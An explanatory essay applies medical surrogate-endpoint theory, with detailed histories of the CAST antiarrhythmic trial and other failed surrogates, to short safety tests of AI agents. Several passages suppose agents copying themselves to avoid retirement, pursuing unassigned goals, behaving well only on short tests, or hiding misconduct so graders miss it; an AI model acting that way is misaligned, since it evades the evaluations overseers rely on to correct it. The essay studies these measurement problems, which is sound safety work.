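# Surrogate endpoints in medicine and short tests of long-run AI behaviour

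## What is a surrogate endpoint, and what would be its counterpart for an AI agent?

A surrogate endpoint is an early or easily taken measurement that researchers use to judge a treatment in place of the outcome that matters. Blood pressure stands in for stroke, and bone density for fractures. Regulators approve many drugs on such evidence. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reports that it did so for 45 percent of the new drugs it approved between 2010 and 2012. Some surrogates have served patients well, but others have led doctors to harm them. Since the late 1980s, statisticians have worked out what conditions a measurement must meet before anyone can rely on it. Developers of artificial intelligence face a similar problem. They want to know how an AI agent, a system that uses software tools to pursue a goal, will behave over months of work, and they try to judge this from tests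 that last minutes or hours.

### Blood pressure and stroke

In a randomised trial, investigators assign participants by chance either to receive a treatment or to go without it, usually taking a dummy pill (a placebo) instead. The two groups therefore start out alike on average, and any later difference too large for luck to explain comes from the treatment. This difference is called the treatment effect, and a trial yields one for each thing the investigators measure.

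*Prevention of stroke by antihypertensive drug treatment in older persons* (SHEP Cooperative Research Group, 1991) reported a trial of 4,736 people aged 60 and over with a systolic pressure (the higher figure in a blood-pressure reading) of at least 160 mm Hg. About half received a low dose of the drug chlorthalidone, with atenolol added if needed, and the rest received placebo. Over five years, systolic pressure averaged 143 mm Hg in the treated group and 155 in the placebo group, a treatment effect of 12 mm Hg. Strokes occurred in 5.2 of every 100 treated participants and 8.2 of every 100 on placebo, a treatment effect of three strokes per 100 people. Here stroke is the true outcome and blood pressure is the surrogate. A fall in blood pressure brings a person no immediate benefit, as the biostatistician Ellenberg (1993) pointed out in *Surrogate endpoints*, but it matters because it prevents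 heart attacks and strokes.

The trial also shows why researchers wanted a substitute. The investigators screened 447,921 people to find participants, whom they followed for an average of four and a half years. More than nine in ten of those on placebo had no stroke in that time, so a trial that counts strokes needs thousands of people to detect a difference, whereas blood pressure can be measured in every participant. Ellenberg adds that a surrogate may be cheaper or less invasive to measure, and that it is available before patients die of something unrelated or switch to other therapies, either of which blurs the comparison. Once trials had shown that lowering blood pressure prevents strokes, makers of new blood-pressure drugs needed only to show that their drugs lowered it. By then, a long trial against placebo would also have been unethical.

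The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's glossary entry *Validated Surrogate Endpoint* (2016) requires a validated surrogate to have a clear biological rationale and "strong evidence that an effect on the surrogate endpoint predicts a specific clinical benefit". Blood pressure meets this standard. Producing that evidence, which is called validation, requires data on both the surrogate and the clinical outcome. US law uses the term "surrogate endpoint" more broadly. It also includes markers that are only "reasonably likely" to predict benefit, as the FDA's *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval* records.

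A surrogate is validated only for a particular context of use, which consists of the outcome, the class of intervention and the population for which researchers propose the substitution. *Study Designs and Statistical Analyses for Biomarker Research* (Gosho, Nagashima and Sato, 2012) holds that the idea is useful only if researchers specify all three. This matters because, according to the FDA, some therapies that improved a validated surrogate turned out useless or harmful in a new setting, usually through effects that the surrogate did not measure.

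### The same parts for an AI agent

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new safeguard makes agents behave better. The intervention here is the safeguard, but it could also be a training method or a new model version. The developer gives the agent a set of one-hour tasks in a closed test environment, once with the safeguard and once without, and reviewers count the cases of misconduct, in which the agent broke a rule or deceived someone. The proposed surrogate is the number of these cases per 1,000 one-hour tasks.

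The true outcome is misconduct per 1,000 agent-days over three months of operation, where an agent-day is one agent working for one day. Eleven agents running for three months supply roughly 1,000 agent-days. The true outcome includes misconduct that may not have time to develop within an hour, such as an agent pursuing a goal nobody assigned over several weeks. If the safeguard reduces misconduct from 12 to 4 per 1,000 tasks (invented figures), its treatment effect on the surrogate is a reduction of 8 per 1,000 tasks. But the developer needs to know its effect on misconduct per 1,000 agent-days.

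| | Blood-pressure trial | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | A drug | A safeguard, training method or model version |
| Comparison | Placebo | The same agent without the change |
| Unit | A patient | A model, or one run of it |
| Surrogate | Systolic blood pressure | Misconduct per 1,000 one-hour tasks |
| True outcome | Strokes over five years | Misconduct per 1,000 agent-days over three months |
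| Who decides on the result | Regulators, then doctors | Mostly developers, with regulators beginning to take part |

The reasons for using surrogates in medicine apply well to AI agents. Three months is a long time to delay a release, and serious misconduct may be so rare that a developer would have to watch many agents to see any. When misconduct occurs in real operation, it harms someone. A developer may also update or withdraw an agent before the three months are up, much as a patient may die of something else before the outcome of interest can be observed.

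The unit of study is harder to define for AI agents than for patients, because patients are separate people, while all runs of one model share the same network. A developer who asks whether the safeguard works on this particular model can treat each run as a unit and produce as many as the budget allows. If the question is whether safeguards of this kind work on models in general, each model is one unit, and there are far fewer models than runs. The days within a run are not separate units, because an agent that has settled into a bad habit on Monday will probably still have it on Tuesday.

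Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, raises the same difficulty about red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke harmful output, because the prompts often come from a few templates. The standard correction divides the number of observations by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of observations in each cluster and ρ is the correlation among them. Eleven runs of 90 days give 990 agent-days. If the correlation within each run is 0.1, the divisor is 9.9, and the 990 agent-days carry about as much information as 100 independent ones.

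Kaur observes that every major AI laboratory publishes safety evaluations before it deploys a model, and that regulators have begun to treat these evaluations as the main empirical basis for oversight. Because a laboratory that tests its own model has a stake in the result, Kaur sees a conflict of interest that better methods cannot remove, and recommends independent evaluation.

### Three claims about a test

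People who call a test valid may mean that it measures what it is meant to measure, that its scores correlate with the true outcome across models, or that a change in its score predicts a change in the true outcome. Only the last makes the test a surrogate. People often treat evidence for one of these claims as evidence for another.

A test has what psychologists call construct validity if it measures what it is meant to measure. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that a common type of safety test lacks it. The tester describes a situation to a language model, for example that its company will retire it tomorrow, and asks whether it would secretly copy itself. An agent in that situation would receive a stream of chat messages, e-mails and files, with the news of its replacement somewhere among them. It would have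 the tools to act, and nobody would ask it what it would do. They call their evidence preliminary, but the difference between answering and acting is hard to dispute. Short agentic tasks avoid much of this problem because the system does act.

The agent's behaviour still has to be graded, often by another language model. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, works through a case in which such a grader recognises 90 percent of good outputs and 95 percent of bad ones. If the grader is three percentage points worse at recognising good outputs from the changed system, a true improvement of 2 points appears as a decline of 0.25 points. Running more tasks only makes the wrong figure more precise. An error in the opposite direction would be more worrying for the developer with the safeguard. If the safeguard makes misconduct harder for the grader to spot, the count falls even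 though the misconduct continues.

Now suppose that the grading is sound and that three models commit 20, 10 and 5 acts of misconduct per 1,000 tasks on the test. Over three months of operation, they commit 8, 4 and 2 per 1,000 agent-days. These numbers are invented, and the test predicts behaviour better here than experience suggests it would. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that benchmark performance alone does not reliably predict real-world behaviour. But if the invented numbers held, the scores would correlate with the true outcome across models, and a customer choosing among the three could safely rely on the test.

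The rate in a short test need not equal the long-run rate for the test to serve as a surrogate, just as a blood pressure reading need not equal a stroke rate. Much criticism of AI tests concerns the difference between test scores and results in use. Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, discuss language models that identified medical conditions with 95 percent accuracy from complete written cases, but with 34 percent accuracy when real users consulted them. With a gap that wide, the test score can't be used to forecast how users will fare. But the gap doesn't show whether a model that improves on the written cases also improves with users.

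The developer of the middle model now trains it on exercises that resemble the test, and its count falls from 10 to 5. If the pattern across the three models holds, its misconduct in operation should fall from 4 to 2. That will happen if the training changed the model's conduct generally. If the model learned only to behave well on short tasks of this type, the rate in operation will stay at 4, and if it learned to hide what it does, the rate could rise. In these last two cases, the original ranking was still correct, but it rested on differences among the models that the training did not reproduce.

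Blood pressure passes this harder test. According to the *Update of the clinical guideline for hypertension diagnosis and treatment in Iran*, an analysis of 123 studies with 613,815 participants found that each 10 mm Hg reduction in systolic pressure lowered the risk of stroke by 23 to 33 percent. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack failed the test because, although patients who had them were more likely to die suddenly, drugs that suppressed them increased deaths.

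Raman and colleagues cite a milder failure in which the intervention was an AI system. In a study by Abaluck and colleagues, health workers judged patient notes to be better when a language model had helped write them, but the model's help did not make the workers better at giving tests to the patients who needed them. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, a 2026 review of 210 such benchmarks, likewise warns that halving a toxicity score need not halve the harm. A high score is not enough to show whether a proxy has diverged from its target, which according to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) requires measuring both independently.

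### Who has compared AI tests with surrogate endpoints

Surrogate endpoints were used well outside medicine before the idea was applied to AI testing. *Predictions as Surrogates* (Ji, Lei and Zrnic, 2026) describes their spread from clinical trials to economics and then to technology firms. In economics, researchers used short-term employment and earnings to estimate the long-term effects of a Californian job-training programme. Technology firms use experiments of two weeks or less to judge a new feature's long-run effects.

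Much of the recent work on surrogates and AI uses the AI system to supply the measurement. Ji, Lei and Zrnic treat a model's predictions as cheap surrogates for costly data. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* applies surrogate theory to language models that stand in for human users in product experiments. In medicine, *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data* (2026) covers the use of AI predictions in place of clinical outcomes, and cautions that a good surrogate has different properties from a good predictor. In a study of an agent's conduct, the AI system instead receives the intervention, as the patient does in a trial.

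A few authors have made that comparison. The surrogate science project lists two surrogacy problems in AI safety: testing safety interventions on stand-in models, called "model organisms", and using a model's written reasoning as a guide to its internal computation. Kaur briefly states that a proxy supports claims about an outcome only if it predicts that outcome in the target population. This condition is looser than the medical one, because a score can predict an outcome even when changes in the score don't predict changes in the outcome. Raman and colleagues go further for health care. They class the link between a proxy and a clinical outcome as an assumption that no benchmark can check from its own data, and they recommend that developers look for evidence of the link in the literature or run a new trial.

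Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, applies the medical framework most fully. The unit of analysis is a change to a product, such as a revised prompt or a swapped model. The evidence is a record of past changes, with the treatment effect of each on an offline test and on users. The aim is to find out whether the effect on the test predicts the effect on users among changes of the same class.

Schultzberg tried the method on 183 headline experiments from the Upworthy Research Archive. A language model rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the true outcome was how often people clicked. Both effects could be measured fairly precisely, but effects on the ratings explained only about 2 percent of the variation in effects on clicks. Under the resulting decision rule, every change still needed a live experiment. The weak link is not very surprising, since clarity and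 clicks are different things, but it shows that measuring a test precisely is not enough to make it a surrogate.

Schultzberg's outcomes are engagement, revenue and resolved support requests, and in the paper's main example the outcome is known after seven days. Neither Schultzberg nor the others discuss rare misconduct by agents that run for months. Anyone applying surrogate theory to the long-run behaviour of such agents therefore has no established method to borrow and has to derive the requirements from the medical criteria.

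## How did drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats come to raise deaths?

In the 1980s many doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because survivors with such beats were more likely to die suddenly. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), a randomised trial sponsored by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, tested whether the drugs saved lives. In 1989 it showed that two of them more than doubled the risk of death. This was an unusually clear failure of a surrogate, because the investigators had checked that the drugs suppressed the irregular beats in the same patients whose deaths they later counted.

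### Why doctors treated the extra beats

A heart attack kills part of the heart muscle. Afterwards, many patients have extra beats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers, though they often feel nothing. The NHLBI estimated that 8 to 15 percent of people who recover from a heart attack die within the following year, about half of them suddenly and presumably from a disturbance of rhythm. Earlier studies had linked frequent extra beats to a higher risk of death, whether or not the heart pumped well (Maloney's 1989 editorial, *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*). Doctors inferred that the extra beats set off the fatal rhythms and that suppressing the beats would prevent deaths.

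Several drugs could suppress extra heartbeats. From 1982 the NHLBI ran a pilot study that compared four drugs with placebo in about 500 patients, and it planned the full trial based on the results. The pilot measured whether the drugs suppressed extra beats and whether patients tolerated them, but it was too small to compare deaths. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, the sponsor's account, explains that beta blockers, an older class of heart drug, had reduced deaths after heart attacks, but nobody knew whether they did so by suppressing extra beats or in some other way.

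The surrogate was also hard to measure, because the number of extra beats varies greatly from day to day. Pratt, Hallstrom and colleagues (1991) looked at the 100 pilot patients who took placebo for a year in *Avoiding interpretive pitfalls when assessing arrhythmia suppression after myocardial infarction*. After one recording, 27 percent of them seemed to have responded to treatment, because their extra beats had fallen by at least 70 percent. After six recordings, 48 percent did. A doctor who checked often enough could therefore credit a drug with an improvement that would have happened anyway.

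Flecainide reached the US market in 1986 and encainide in 1987. The FDA had approved them for life-threatening rhythm disturbances, and for milder ones with symptoms if the doctor judged the benefit worth the risk. Maloney reports that doctors also used them widely to suppress benign extra beats, and that advertisements in medical journals played down the risk that the drugs could themselves disturb the rhythm. The manufacturers estimated that more than 200,000 Americans were taking one of the two drugs in April 1989.

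Cardiologists knew of this danger from experience. *How the university cardiologist treats ventricular premature beats* reports a survey answered by 65 university cardiologists, 98 percent of whom had seen a patient's rhythm worsen on such drugs. But they had no reason to expect many deaths. Pratt and Moye (1990) note in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* that the drug companies' records on encainide and flecainide covered more than 3,000 patients and showed no sign of a hazard on the scale that CAST revealed.

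### Patients in whom the drugs had already worked

In 1987, CAST began enrolling patients who had survived a heart attack, had at least six extra heartbeats an hour, and had mild symptoms or none. Before randomising anyone, the investigators tried encainide, flecainide or moricizine on each patient, looking for a drug that cut extra beats by at least 80 percent and runs of rapid beats by at least 90 percent. This phase was open-label, meaning that doctors and patients knew which drug the patient was taking. Patients who reached both targets entered the main trial, where they were randomly assigned to continue on the drug that had worked or switch to a matching placebo.

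According to the *Preliminary report* (1989), 2,309 patients had entered the open-label phase by 30 March 1989, and 1,727 of them, or 75 percent, had gone on to the main trial. If the investigators had randomised all 2,309, the drugs' failure to suppress the extra beats in a quarter of the patients could easily have explained a disappointing result. The open-label phase ruled out that explanation. Some patients probably qualified through natural variation, as the pilot study suggests, but the demanding target of 80 percent suppression kept their number down.

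The selection also favoured the drugs by removing patients who tolerated them badly. In *Events in the cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial (CAST)*, Wyse, Hallstrom and colleagues (1991) followed 318 patients who survived the open-label phase but did not enter the main trial. About 70 percent had dropped out because of side effects or because the drugs did not suppress their extra beats. Of the 318 patients, 8.5 percent died or needed resuscitation, compared with 4 percent of patients on placebo. Most of this difference came from the 318 patients' poorer health at the start, since it lost statistical significance once the researchers compared patients in similar condition. The main trial therefore tested the drugs on relatively healthy patients who responded to them and seemed to tolerate them.

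This pattern helps explain why doctors misjudged the drugs from everyday experience. Across the two CAST trials, patients whose extra beats were easy to suppress had about a 40 percent lower rate of arrhythmic death than patients whose extra beats were hard to suppress. A doctor who saw the first group live longer would naturally credit the drug, but easy suppression was partly a sign of a healthier heart. An AI developer could make the same mistake by comparing models that respond to a safeguard with models that do not, instead of comparing the same models with and without it.

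### Sixty-three deaths against twenty-six

On 11 April 1989 an independent safety board reviewed the interim data and was surprised to find that 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, against 22 of the 725 on placebo. The investigators stopped both drugs later that month. The final analysis covers 1,498 patients followed for an average of ten months. NEJM Journal Watch reports that 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, against 26 of the 743 on placebo.

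Of the 755 patients on the drugs, 63 died (8.3 percent), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5 percent). Patients on the drugs were therefore 2.4 times as likely to die, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 1.5 to 3.7. This amounts to 4.8 extra deaths for every 100 patients treated, or one for every 21.

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) | Extra deaths per 100 treated |
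|---|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 | 3.5 |
| Other heart disease | 17 | 5 | 1.6 |
| Not related to the heart | 3 | 5 | −0.3 |
| All causes | 63 | 26 | 4.8 |

Published accounts differ slightly on what these figures include. In *Prevalence, characteristics and significance of ventricular premature complexes and ventricular tachycardia*, Denes, Gillis and colleagues (1991) describe the same 63 and 26 as deaths or resuscitated cardiac arrests, so a few of these patients may have survived, though this would not change the conclusion.

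Most of the extra deaths came from arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent. Deaths from other heart disease also rose, mostly because more patients on the drugs had a new heart attack and went into shock, in which the heart is too weak to keep blood circulating.

Trials that stop early can exaggerate an effect, because investigators tend to stop them when the difference happens to be large. *Why clinical trial outcomes fail to translate into benefits for patients* (Heneghan, Goldacre and Mahtani, 2017) cites simulations in which trials that stopped early after few events greatly overestimated modest effects. CAST shows some sign of this. The preliminary report gave a relative risk of 3.6 for arrhythmic deaths and cardiac arrests, while the final counts of 43 on the drugs and 16 on placebo give 2.6. But the relative risk of death from any cause barely changed, from 2.5 to 2.4.

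Without a placebo group, doctors would have struggled to notice the harm. They expected 8 to 15 percent of heart-attack survivors to die within a year, so the 8.3 percent who died on the drugs would not have looked unusual. *Events in the cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (1991) puts the one-year mortality of the placebo patients at only 3.9 percent, and the exclusion of sicker patients explains at least part of this. Fainting, heart failure and non-fatal rhythm disturbances were about equally common in both groups, so they gave little warning. The excess of arrhythmic deaths continued throughout the follow-up, according to Pratt and Moye, so a few days of close observation at the start of treatment would have missed most of it.

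Even the original link between extra beats and death was hard to find in the trial. Denes and colleagues found that, among patients who took the drugs, those with more extra beats before treatment were more likely to die, but they found no such relation in the placebo group. With only 26 events on placebo, they could easily have missed a moderate relation. The patients in CAST may also have differed from those in the earlier studies on which doctors had based their reasoning.

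No one knows how many people the drugs killed outside the trial. Thomas Moore's book *Deadly Medicine* compared the toll to the losses in a war. Anderson, Pratt and colleagues (1997), in *Impact of the food and drug administration approval of flecainide and encainide*, checked this claim against national death rates from coronary heart disease. The rate fell steadily from 126 per 100,000 people in 1985 to 103 in 1990, even while sales of the drugs were at their peak. They concluded that the data ruled out 6,000 to 25,000 extra deaths a year. A smaller number could have gone unnoticed in statistics this broad, and most people who took the drugs may have faced less danger than the patients in CAST.

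### The trial of moricizine

By April 1989, moricizine had shown no significant excess of deaths, but only 272 patients had entered its comparison with placebo, too few to show whether the drug raised deaths. The investigators continued with moricizine alone in a second trial, CAST-II. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) lists the changes they made. They sought patients at higher risk, whose left ventricle pumped out at most 40 percent of its blood with each beat, and they allowed a higher dose. They also added a comparison group to the first two weeks of treatment. Every patient in the original trial had taken an active drug during this phase, so nobody could tell how many of the deaths in it the drugs had caused.

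The new comparison showed that moricizine was dangerous in the first two weeks. Of the 665 patients who started on it, 17 died or had a cardiac arrest within 14 days, compared with 3 of the 660 who received placebo or no treatment, or about two extra cases per 100 patients. In the long-term phase, 49 patients on moricizine and 42 on placebo died or had a cardiac arrest because of arrhythmia, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

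The investigators stopped the trial in 1991 because of the early deaths and because they calculated that the chance of finding a survival benefit by continuing had fallen below 8 percent. The American College of Cardiology's summary, *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial II* (2010), quotes their conclusion that using moricizine in this way was "not only ineffective but also harmful". The evidence of harm comes from the first two weeks. The long-term phase showed no sign of a benefit but did not establish further harm.

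### How the drugs could cause fatal rhythms

Each heartbeat is a wave of electrical activity that spreads through the heart muscle, driven by sodium flowing into the cells through channels in their membranes. Flecainide and encainide block these channels, which makes it harder for extra beats to arise and spread but also slows the normal wave. Karakasis, Grigoriou and colleagues (2026), in *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, explain why this slowing is dangerous in muscle that is short of blood (ischaemic). Fewer sodium channels are already available there, so the drug slows the wave much more and may stop it in some places. The wave can then travel around those places, return to muscle that has recovered, and activate it again. This circuit can turn into ventricular fibrillation, in which the ventricles quiver and pump no blood.

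On this account, the action that suppressed the extra beats also made episodes of ischaemia more deadly. The best evidence from the patients themselves is in *Interaction of ischaemia and encainide/flecainide treatment*, where Greenberg, Dwyer and colleagues (1995) counted each patient's first event, whether chest pain from poor blood supply, a non-fatal heart attack, or a cardiac death or arrest. The two groups had almost the same number of events, 131 on the drugs and 129 on placebo, but 55 of those on the drugs were fatal, against 17 on placebo. The drugs seemed to turn episodes of ischaemia that patients would have survived into deaths, without causing more episodes.

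A comparison of patients with different kinds of heart attack supports this. Anderson, Platia and colleagues (1994), in *Interaction of baseline characteristics with the hazard of encainide, flecainide, and moricizine*, found that the drugs multiplied the death rate by 7.9 in patients whose heart attack had not left a mark called a Q wave on the electrical recording, and by 1.8 in the other patients. Cardiologists take the missing Q wave as a sign that some of the threatened muscle is still alive but poorly supplied with blood.

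Experiments on dogs also fit this explanation. According to *Narrow therapeutic index drugs*, a review of flecainide's pharmacology, the drug disturbed the heart rhythm of dogs with acute ischaemia at the concentrations doctors aim for in patients. In dogs whose heart attack had healed, this took concentrations about 20 times higher.

The explanation is broadly well supported, but it is still a reconstruction. Greenberg and colleagues assumed that ischaemia caused the non-fatal events, and both analyses of the patients came after the result was known. Packer, Munger and colleagues (1997), in *Mechanism of lethal proarrhythmia observed in the cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, note that many animal experiments produced fairly stable rhythm disturbances, which would not account for sudden deaths. They suggest that stress hormones make the drug's effect worse in damaged tissue. A fatal circuit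 also does not explain the deaths from shock, but flecainide weakens the heart's contractions, which may have contributed to them.

If ischaemia was the main cause, the result should not apply equally to everyone with heart disease. Most patients in CAST had had a recent heart attack, and more than a third had received no treatment to reopen or bypass their blocked arteries. Karakasis and colleagues argue that guidelines extended the warning too far, as does *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* (Tsiachris, Kotoulas and colleagues, 2025). Flecainide remains a standard treatment for atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm of the heart's upper chambers, in patients without structural heart disease. The evidence on its safety in stable coronary disease is mixed and comes mostly from non-randomised studies. In one large cohort, patients with obstructed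 arteries fared worse on flecainide and similar drugs than on an alternative.

### Cholesterol and blood sugar

People with more HDL ("good") cholesterol have fewer heart attacks. The drug torcetrapib raised HDL cholesterol by blocking a protein that moves cholesterol out of HDL particles. The American College of Cardiology's *Investigation of Lipid Level Management to Understand its Impact in Atherosclerotic Events* (2010) summarises a trial in which 15,067 high-risk patients took atorvastatin, an established cholesterol drug, with either torcetrapib or placebo. After a year, HDL cholesterol had risen by 34.2 mg/dl with torcetrapib and 0.5 mg/dl with placebo. LDL cholesterol, the harmful kind, had fallen by 21.5 mg/dl with torcetrapib and hardly changed with placebo.

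Torcetrapib improved both measures, but 6.2 percent of the patients taking it had a heart attack, a stroke or another major cardiovascular event, compared with 5.0 percent of the others. The death rate was also higher, at 1.2 percent compared with 0.8 percent. The investigators had planned to follow patients for four and a half years but stopped after a median of 550 days.

Systolic blood pressure rose by 5.4 mm Hg with torcetrapib and by 0.9 mm Hg without it. Blood pressure is a well-validated surrogate, so the rise seemed a likely cause of the deaths. Yet among patients on the drug, those with little or no rise in pressure died more often than the others. This does not rule out blood pressure as a cause, because seriously ill patients may have low pressure for other reasons. The investigators also suspected that the drug did harm by raising the hormone aldosterone or by blocking its target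 protein, but the cause remains unknown.

Rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug, lowered blood glucose and HbA1c, the share of haemoglobin that carries sugar, which reflects average glucose over the preceding months. Regulators in the United States and Europe approved it on this basis in 1999 and 2000. *Surrogate endpoints in trials* (Ciani, Manyara and colleagues, 2022) describes the longer trials that followed, including RECORD, which followed 4,447 patients for six years. In RECORD, adding rosiglitazone to standard treatment did not reduce cardiovascular risk, and more patients went into hospital with heart failure. The trials also pointed to a possible increase in heart attacks. The drug left the European market in 2010. The evidence of harm is less direct than for encainide and flecainide, because a rise in deaths was not the main finding. But patients had taken rosiglitazone for a decade without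 the heart protection that better glucose control had seemed likely to bring.

The ACCORD trial tested a treatment target instead of a single drug. Its more than 10,000 participants had type 2 diabetes, a high risk of heart disease, and a median HbA1c of 8.1 percent at the start. According to NEJM Journal Watch, doctors used whatever drugs they needed to aim for a level below 6.0 percent in the intensive group and between 7.0 and 7.9 percent in the standard group. The investigators ended the intensive treatment after an average of three and a half years, when 257 patients in the intensive group had died, compared with 203 in the standard group, or about one extra death per 100 patients.

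Chance could explain the ACCORD result more easily than the CAST result. The death rate was 22 percent higher in the intensive group, with a confidence interval from 1 to 46 percent. Heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths combined were slightly less common in that group, though this could be due to chance. Dangerously low blood sugar was more frequent with intensive treatment, but few deaths were traceable to it, and the European Society of Hypertension's *Hypertension 2008* (2008) notes that the investigators had no clear explanation for the increase in deaths. ACCORD shows that a lower HbA1c, reached by these means in these patients, did not lengthen life, but it does not show that lowering glucose is harmful in general.

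### How typical are these failures?

Of 626 randomised trials published in 2005 and 2006, 107 (17 percent) used a surrogate as their main outcome, according to a review that Ciani and colleagues cite. Only about a third of those 107 discussed whether the surrogate was valid.

Ciani, Buyse and colleagues (2013), in *Comparison of treatment effect sizes associated with surrogate and final patient relevant outcomes*, asked whether trials that use surrogates report larger benefits than trials that measure outcomes of direct importance to patients, such as death. They compared trials of both kinds published in six leading medical journals over the same two years. They measured benefit by the odds ratio, which is the odds of a bad result with treatment divided by the odds without it. A ratio further below 1 means a larger benefit.

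After adjustment for other differences between the trials, the odds ratios in trials with surrogate outcomes and trials with patient-relevant outcomes differed by a factor of 1.46 (95 percent confidence interval 1.05 to 2.04). As a hypothetical example, if the average odds ratio were 0.80 in trials with patient-relevant outcomes, it would be about 0.55 in trials with surrogates. Differences in risk of bias did not explain the gap. However, the confidence interval is wide, and its lower end is close to 1, which would mean no difference.

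The 2022 paper by Ciani and colleagues describes the result as an overestimate of health benefits by more than 40 percent. That claim is stronger than the comparison supports, because the two groups of trials tested different treatments for different diseases. An overestimate would mean that the effect on the surrogate implied a larger benefit than the same treatment produced, and showing this requires both measurements for each treatment. A larger effect on the surrogate can also be legitimate, since a drug may lower blood pressure in most people who take it and prevent a stroke in only a few of them. The comparison does show that readers should not take the size of an effect on a surrogate for the size of the benefit to patients.

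Neither the ratio nor the famous cases show how often a drug that improves a surrogate harms patients. Authors choose the famous cases because they are striking, while surrogates that work attract little attention. Heneghan and colleagues, who are critical of surrogates in general, consider blood pressure well established, along with eye pressure in glaucoma. But known failures can also understate the problem, because this kind of harm usually comes to light only when someone runs a trial large enough to count deaths. More than 200,000 people were taking encainide or flecainide when CAST reported its results, and without that trial both drugs might still have been considered successes.

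## Why is it not enough that a measure predicts the outcome?

A measure can predict death well among patients and still give a false forecast of what a drug will do, because the drug may change the relation between the measure and death. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, gave the first formal criterion for whether a trial can use a measure in place of the true outcome. The paper appeared in April 1989, the month the CAST investigators stopped giving patients encainide and flecainide. Much of the later work refines Prentice's criterion or looks for one that is easier to check.

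### A forecast that goes wrong

Suppose that 80 percent of untreated patients with some disease have a certain marker in their blood (all the numbers here are invented). Within a year, 4 percent of the patients with the marker die, compared with 1 percent of those without it, so 3.4 percent die overall (0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 1). A new drug lowers the share of patients with the marker to 20 percent. If patients with and without the marker still died at the same rates as before, 1.6 percent would die overall (0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1), and the drug would prevent more than half of the deaths.

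Then someone runs a trial that counts deaths.

| | Untreated | Treated |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the marker | 80% | 20% |
| Risk of death with the marker | 4% | 10% |
| Risk of death without the marker | 1% | 7.5% |
| Risk of death overall | 3.4% | 8.0% |

With the drug, deaths rise from 3.4 to 8.0 percent, although the marker predicts death in both treated and untreated patients. Among treated patients, those with the marker are a third more likely to die than those without it. The forecast of fewer deaths failed because the fall in the marker lowered the risk of death by only 1.8 percentage points, while treated patients had a risk 6 to 6.5 points higher than untreated patients with the same marker status.

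A doctor who saw only treated patients could not discover this, because those whose marker disappeared would do better than the rest. In CAST, for example, patients whose abnormal heartbeats were easily suppressed did better than the others.

### The Prentice criterion

Let Z stand for the treatment (drug or placebo), S for the surrogate and Y for the true outcome. The Prentice criterion is that Y is independent of Z given S:

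P(Y | S, Z) = P(Y | S)

A surrogate passes this test if, once a doctor knows a patient's surrogate value, learning whether the patient took the drug does not improve the prediction of the outcome. The marker fails the test for the invented drug, because a patient with the marker has a 4 percent risk of death without the drug and 10 percent with it.

Prentice wrote the criterion for the rate at which patients die at each moment, given the whole history of the surrogate up to then. Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin (1992), in *Statistical Validation of Intermediate Endpoints for Chronic Diseases*, rewrote it for outcomes that either happen or do not. In their version, the risk in each treatment group is a sum over the possible values s of the surrogate:

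P(Y = 1 | Z) = Σ P(Y = 1 | S = s, Z) × P(S = s | Z)

If the criterion holds, the first factor is the same in both groups, so the treatment can change the risk only by changing how many patients have each value of S. A drug that does not affect the surrogate therefore cannot affect the true outcome.

The reverse inference, from a change in the surrogate to a change in the outcome, requires two further conditions. The surrogate must predict the outcome, so that P(Y | S) differs from P(Y). The drug's effects on the surrogate must also not cancel out across patients, as they would if some gained exactly as much as others lost. Lists of the criteria, such as the one in Molenberghs's *The Statistical Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), also include treatment effects on both the surrogate and the outcome, because without them there is little in the data to check.

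When all this holds, a test of whether the drug affects the surrogate is also a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. This is how Prentice defined a surrogate. He left out the size of the effect because he expected a purely qualitative definition to be much easier to apply.

For a marker that is either present or absent, the criterion also gives the size of the drug's effect on the risk of death. This effect equals the difference in risk between patients with and without the marker, multiplied by the drug's effect on the share of patients who have it. In the invented example, this is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 percentage points, the same as the forecast benefit.

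When a measure takes many values, as blood pressure does, a treatment can improve the average and still make the outcome worse. For example, a drug might lower blood pressure slightly in most patients and dangerously far in a few. Deaths could then rise while the average improved, even if the drug acted only through blood pressure.

The guarantee also applies only to the treatments that the trial compared. Prentice expected that blood pressure might serve as a surrogate for heart disease when comparing blood-pressure drugs, but not when comparing cholesterol drugs. Smoking histories might be used to compare educational programmes against lung cancer, but they would be useless for judging a drug meant to prevent it. Evidence from one comparison can support using a surrogate for closely related treatments, but only with an argument that the treatments work in the same way.

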